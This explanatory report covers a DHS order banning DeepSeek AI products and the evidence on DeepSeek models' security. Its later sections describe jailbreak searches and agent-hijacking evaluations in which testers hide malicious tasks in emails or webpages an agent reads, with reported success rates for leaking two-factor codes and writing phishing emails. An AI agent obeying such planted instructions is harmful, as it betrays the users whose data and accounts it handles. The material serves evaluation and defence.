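A self-hosted copy on an agency's server is most naturally classed as a DeepSeek product on an agency system, because DeepSeek made and published the model. Downloading it for free doesn't change this, since the duty to remove products does not depend on a purchase. DHS also seems to have had such copies in mind. When it described how DeepSeek collects personal information, it referred to "DeepSeek-hosted instances", a phrase that makes sense only if others host instances too.

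The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is much less clear, and Bot Mutiny's detailed account does not define it. On a narrow reading, it means products that run a DeepSeek model or send requests to one. TechSpot reads it roughly this way, writing that agencies must consider what powers the software they buy. This reading would still include a retrained model such as R1 1776, which the American company Perplexity made from R1 to remove Chinese censorship, because R1 1776 retains most of what DeepSeek trained into R1.

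Taken literally, the phrase covers much more. A developer can train a new model on a DeepSeek model's answers, a technique called distillation. The new model contains none of DeepSeek's parameters, but its developer used DeepSeek to make it. A programmer who asked V4.1-Flash to write part of an ordinary payroll system also used DeepSeek to make that system. If the order covers both cases, agencies would have to investigate how their suppliers wrote each piece of software, which few agencies could do.

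The narrow reading is more plausible because neither the distilled model nor the payroll system sends data to China or runs DeepSeek's files. But a contractor that misreads the phrase could lose a federal contract, so cautious companies will probably avoid DeepSeek at every stage until DHS clarifies it.

As Bot Mutiny describes the two instructions, the ban on purchases names DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while only the instruction on removal mentions third-party products. The practical effect is probably the same, since an agency would have little reason to buy a tool that it must immediately remove. But in a dispute over a cancelled contract, a supplier might argue that nothing had barred the agency from buying its product.

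### The reasons DHS gave

Most of the risks DHS listed concern the service: its servers in China, the Chinese authorities' legal access to them, and the personal information and possible tracking that come with an account. DHS added that open-source research had found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the iPhone app, and cited an analysis by NowSecure. If that is the company's analysis of February 2025, it was 17 months old when DHS cited it, and DeepSeek could have changed the app since.

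None of this applies to a model on an agency's own server. DHS addressed that case in one sentence: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." Protect AI's check of R1 suggested that malware is mainly a danger in copies that other people have modified, which an agency can largely avoid. A model's vulnerability to agent hijacking is harder to guard against and would be a better reason to remove self-hosted copies. DHS may have meant this by "other security vulnerabilities", but it did not elaborate in the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes.

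There is still a practical case for a broad ban, because a single rule is easier to follow and to audit. Without the ban, DHS would have to trust every agency to download the right file, keep it isolated, and know which of its suppliers had done the same. However, a broad ban also prevents low-risk uses unless CISA grants an exception.

Singling out DeepSeek is harder to justify on the stated grounds. Johnson observes that the order names no other Chinese AI developer, although US officials have also worried about Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Chinese law applies to both companies too, so if the danger is that the Chinese state can demand data from a company in China, an agency gains little by replacing DeepSeek's app with Kimi's, which the order would not prevent. Johnson adds that some of the privacy concerns could apply equally to American models.

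On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The order does not mention this complaint.

### Objections from Beijing

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded on 20 October that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising technology and trade, and would safeguard its companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory, said it disregarded the consensus between the Chinese and US presidents, and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause China substantive harm, according to Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

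In these reports, neither ministry answered the claim that Chinese authorities could obtain what American officials type into DeepSeek. The charge of discrimination is stronger, because the order names one company for a risk that many share. Still, a government has wide freedom to choose its own suppliers, and the order doesn't close off DeepSeek's much larger private market in the United States.

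The Chinese analysts Zhang quotes focus mostly on cost. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, expects the ban to raise AI costs substantially for agencies and their contractors, who will have to buy more expensive models. He gives no figures, and the government has not published how much agencies were using DeepSeek, which would determine the size of the effect. Several agencies had already blocked it in 2025, so direct use may have been small.

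Contractors may have more to replace. Zhang cites CNBC's finding that since February 2026, Chinese models have accounted for over 30%, and as much as 46%, of US companies' weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The share among federal suppliers is probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around between models. Given these figures, though, some products sold to agencies likely contain a Chinese model. DHS did not aim to stop the worldwide spread of DeepSeek's models, and Ma also expects the order to have little effect on it, because anyone can download and run the models.

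### Since October 2026

There has been no public sign of a lawsuit by DeepSeek, an exception from CISA or a change to the order. The 2018 act lets a company petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice. If DHS notified DeepSeek in July, the deadline has passed. If publication in October counts as notice, the company has until the second half of December.

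A petition would face a difficult precedent because the same court has upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from its supply chain. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the judges based that decision on a broad reading of the 2018 act.

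## Tests of jailbreaking, agent hijacking and censorship

DHS barred DeepSeek's models even from agencies' own servers but offered little evidence that a self-hosted copy is dangerous. The best evidence on that question comes from tests of the models' behavior by private researchers and the US government.

### Early tests of R1

In early 2025 Cisco, the American networking company, worked with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania to jailbreak R1. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400, and had a program search for a wording of each that the model would answer. People then checked the results. The program succeeded with all 50, for less than $50 in total.

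R1 was the only one of six models to fail every time, according to SecurityWeek. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and 36% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But they succeeded 96% of the time against Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, according to Futurism. That is only two fewer of the 50 requests than against R1. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened its safeguards, but it did not test this, and Llama did almost as badly without those methods. Cisco also sells a product that tests AI models in a similar way.

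In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster, the chief executive of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI models, measured how often R1 refused questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. R1 censored 1,156 of them. Because Webster chose questions that were likely to be sensitive, the results show which subjects R1 avoided, but not how often it censors political questions in general. He noted that the censorship also affected the open-weight model.

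### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body, part of the standards institute NIST. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, which is the only open-weight model of the four.

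*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, not through DeepSeek's API. The findings therefore apply to a copy on an agency's own server.

CAISI had explained its approach to agent hijacking that January in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's emails, and the testers hide a malicious task in the material the agent has to read. The agent works in a simulated office with simulated tools, so its actions cause no real harm. If it completes the malicious task, the testers count it as hijacked. CAISI built on AgentDojo, a public framework from the university ETH Zurich, and added tasks such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending phishing emails to everyone the user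 was due to meet.

In the September evaluation, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents based on US frontier models. R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. NIST does not name the US models used in either comparison, though "frontier" presumably excludes gpt-oss.

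Some of the rates behind the averages appear in press accounts of the full report, by Ticong and in Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*:

| Test | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's rate | US models' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tries to send out two-factor login codes | R1 | 37% | 4% |
| Hijacked agent produces phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | 0% (leading US model) |
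| Model answers malicious requests under a jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% |
| Answers match misleading Communist Party narratives, in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2–3% |
| Answers match misleading Communist Party narratives, in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2–3% |

The hijacking rates are more informative than the 12-fold ratio, which depends heavily on the low rate for US models. If US models had been hijacked half as often, the ratio would have doubled without DeepSeek's agents becoming any less safe. A 37% or 48% chance of obeying a stranger's hidden instructions is high for an agent with access to an official's email.

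Agents built on American models can also be hijacked. In its January 2025 work, CAISI hijacked an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases with the strongest existing attack. After it developed new attacks for that model with the UK AI Security Institute, the rate rose to 81%. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. A low hijacking rate under known attacks is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will resist a determined attacker who studies it.

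### Censorship in the app and in the weights

DeepSeek can filter answers on its servers after the model has generated them. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, describes the chatbot deleting its answers on sensitive subjects. A self-hosted copy lacks this filter but keeps any behavior DeepSeek trained into the model, such as avoiding a subject or repeating the government's position. *R1dacted* (2025) reported that R1's censorship extended beyond the online service.

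CAISI measured the trained behaviour with 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. A model's score is the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points that its answers agree with. For example, an answer that agreed with two of a question's ten talking points would score 20%.

NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the US models did. V3.1's rates suggest that this ratio fits its Chinese answers better than its English ones, which echoed the narratives at only about twice the US rate. Even its Chinese answers agreed with only about one talking point in eight.

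In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that used a larger set of questions. In Chinese, answers from R1-0528 and Kimi each agreed with about 26% of the talking points, compared with 7% for Kimi in English. These scores are not comparable with the September ones, so the higher figures do not show that censorship increased.

R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Using data from the non-profit SpeechMap, China Media Project (2025) had already described it in June as DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release. The model often answered questions about China with standard government phrases.

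*Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin, whereas CAISI found that language matters. The filters on the companies' servers may explain the different results, since CAISI tested DeepSeek's weights without them.

The American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also leaned further towards Beijing's position when they answered in Chinese, according to research that Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *Fortune*. She also cites a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can influence answers about China. Some of the gap between DeepSeek's Chinese and English answers may therefore come from the text available in Chinese rather than from deliberate training.

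The effect also appears in answers about countries other than China. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, asked models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in those countries. DeepSeek switched to CCP messaging in about a quarter of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and Kimi in about a third. A foreign ministry that used a self-hosted DeepSeek model to draft country briefings would have reason to worry about this, even though its data stayed on its own servers.

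Retraining may not fully remove the political guidance embedded in Chinese models. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on these models struggled to remove it.

### Political words in coding requests

Political training may also affect work with no political purpose. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on the code R1 wrote when a request contained words the CCP considers sensitive. The probability of security flaws rose by up to 50%, according to a secondhand account, JadeGate's *What Chinese LLMs Censor (And What They Don't)*.

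If that increase is relative, it would raise the share of insecure answers only to about 34%. JadeGate gives a baseline of 22.8%, though that number may come from a different CrowdStrike test. The reported increase is also a maximum, so most trigger words had a smaller effect. The finding gives agencies a reason to check the code R1 writes, but it does not show that DeepSeek intended to sabotage software. The flaws could be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects.

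### DeepSeek's own safety tests

In September 2025, DeepSeek published safety results for R1 with its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers rated the model's inherent safety as "moderate", comparable with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as superior when DeepSeek's separate risk control system was switched on. They acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content and that further training by others could weaken its safeguards.

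According to the safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about 10% of R1's responses were unsafe when DeepSeek used its risk control system, roughly the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. Without the system, more than 20% were unsafe, as with GPT-4o. The system also made DeepSeek's models refuse more often, in about 25% of cases. DeepSeek used 1,120 internal questions for these tests, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). Jailbreaks significantly increased harmful responses from every model DeepSeek tested.

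An agency that hosts R1 itself runs it without the risk control system, so the higher figure applies. DeepSeek compared R1 with models such as GPT-4o and o1, whereas CAISI used GPT-5 and Opus 4, which came out after R1. R1 could therefore be about as safe as an older American model but far less safe than newer ones.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on Springer Nature's community site, calls DeepSeek's safety evaluation thorough but objects that the tests were all static. A fixed set of tests cannot show what happens when an attacker changes approach after each refusal.

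### Newer models

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, covered ability and cost. CAISI found the model to be about eight months behind the US frontier. It scored models on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

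DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models that were two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between these results and CAISI's. V4 Pro did well on several public science and mathematics tests, but it scored 44% on PortBench, a private software test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them to make DeepSeek look bad.

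The cost comparison had reversed since 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that in the earlier evaluation, GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results. V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

CAISI did not publish hijacking, jailbreak or censorship results with that evaluation, but other researchers soon tested V4 Pro's safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that the model refused every harmful request made directly. Jailbreaks got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of cases in every area tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. One jailbreak was already public and had been written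 for an earlier DeepSeek model. The researchers used DeepSeek's official API, so any protections on the company's servers did not stop the jailbreaks either.

Results vary with the model and the test. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that V3.2-Speciale, another DeepSeek model, gave unsafe answers in 11.67% of cases without an attack and 45.33% under jailbreaks, while Claude models stayed close to zero. The jailbreak rate is well below the one FAR.AI found.

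The largest hijacking test of V4 comes from Tencent, a Chinese competitor of DeepSeek. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek's open-source agent software with V4 Flash, the smaller V4 model. They combined 16 kinds of material, such as webpages and emails, with 35 malicious goals and various ways of presenting the instructions, which produced 14,560 runs. Attacks fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs when judged by fixed rules and 5.3% when judged by a language model.

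Those averages combine attacks with very different goals. The language-model judge counted 35.7% of runs as successful when the attacker only wanted the agent to output a particular text, but 2.5% when the agent had to take an action, such as sending an email or transferring money. Under the fixed rules, the worst combination of material and format had an attack success rate of 25.5%. These results do not show that DeepSeek has closed the gap with American models. They look much better than R1's and V3.1's in 2025, but Ying and colleagues used different attacks and tested no American model.

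CAISI included V4 in the security tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Beijing company, appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models tested. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, but it withstood attacks tailored to it less well than closed American models did. Its results suggest that a Chinese or open-weight model need not have weak security.

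None of these tests covers V4 Pro's successor, V4.1-Flash.

### Disputes over CAISI's findings

The US government presented the 2025 evaluation in openly political terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". According to Axios, Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

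The AI developer Hartford called CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes uncensored models, so he has a stake in the argument. He says that CAISI blurred the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers and running its weights locally, and that it found no backdoors or spyware in the weights. The distinction is important, but CAISI's security findings concerned how easily others could manipulate the models, which does not require a backdoor.

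Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, whose results might have shown that weak safeguards are common among open models. Cisco's result for Llama supports him. CAISI did include gpt-oss, but one American open-weight model is too few for a good comparison, and NIST's headline figures do not show its results separately. Hartford is also partly right to object to private benchmarks, because outsiders cannot reproduce the results, but keeping the questions private prevents developers from training on them.

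CAISI was more cautious than Lutnick. MeriTalk reported that it called its results preliminary and said its measurements had known "methodological limitations". Its later reports also included findings that favoured Chinese developers, such as V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Those findings make it harder to dismiss the 2025 results as politically motivated, and FAR.AI's independent jailbreak tests also support the results.

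A fair comparison is still difficult. In its July 2026 security tests, CAISI ran the American models with the extra filters their developers provide to the public, but ran the Chinese models without any. An agency that downloaded the Chinese models' weights would also get them without filters, but it could add its own or use a hardened version. Ticong mentions one, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei developed with Zhejiang University and says blocks nearly all common threats.

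Anyone who hosts an open-weight model, Chinese or American, can also remove its safeguards. CAISI notes that its jailbreak results therefore show only the minimum risk of misuse. Banning DeepSeek from government devices does not stop someone who wants help with a cyberattack from downloading the model's weights and removing its refusals.

Hijacking is a more direct concern for an agency than jailbreaking, because the attacker is an outsider and the agency wants the safeguards to work. An agency that runs the model on its own server is still exposed if the agent reads emails or documents from strangers. It can reduce the danger by requiring human approval before the agent sends anything or runs a program, or by using the model only to write text, without access to tools.
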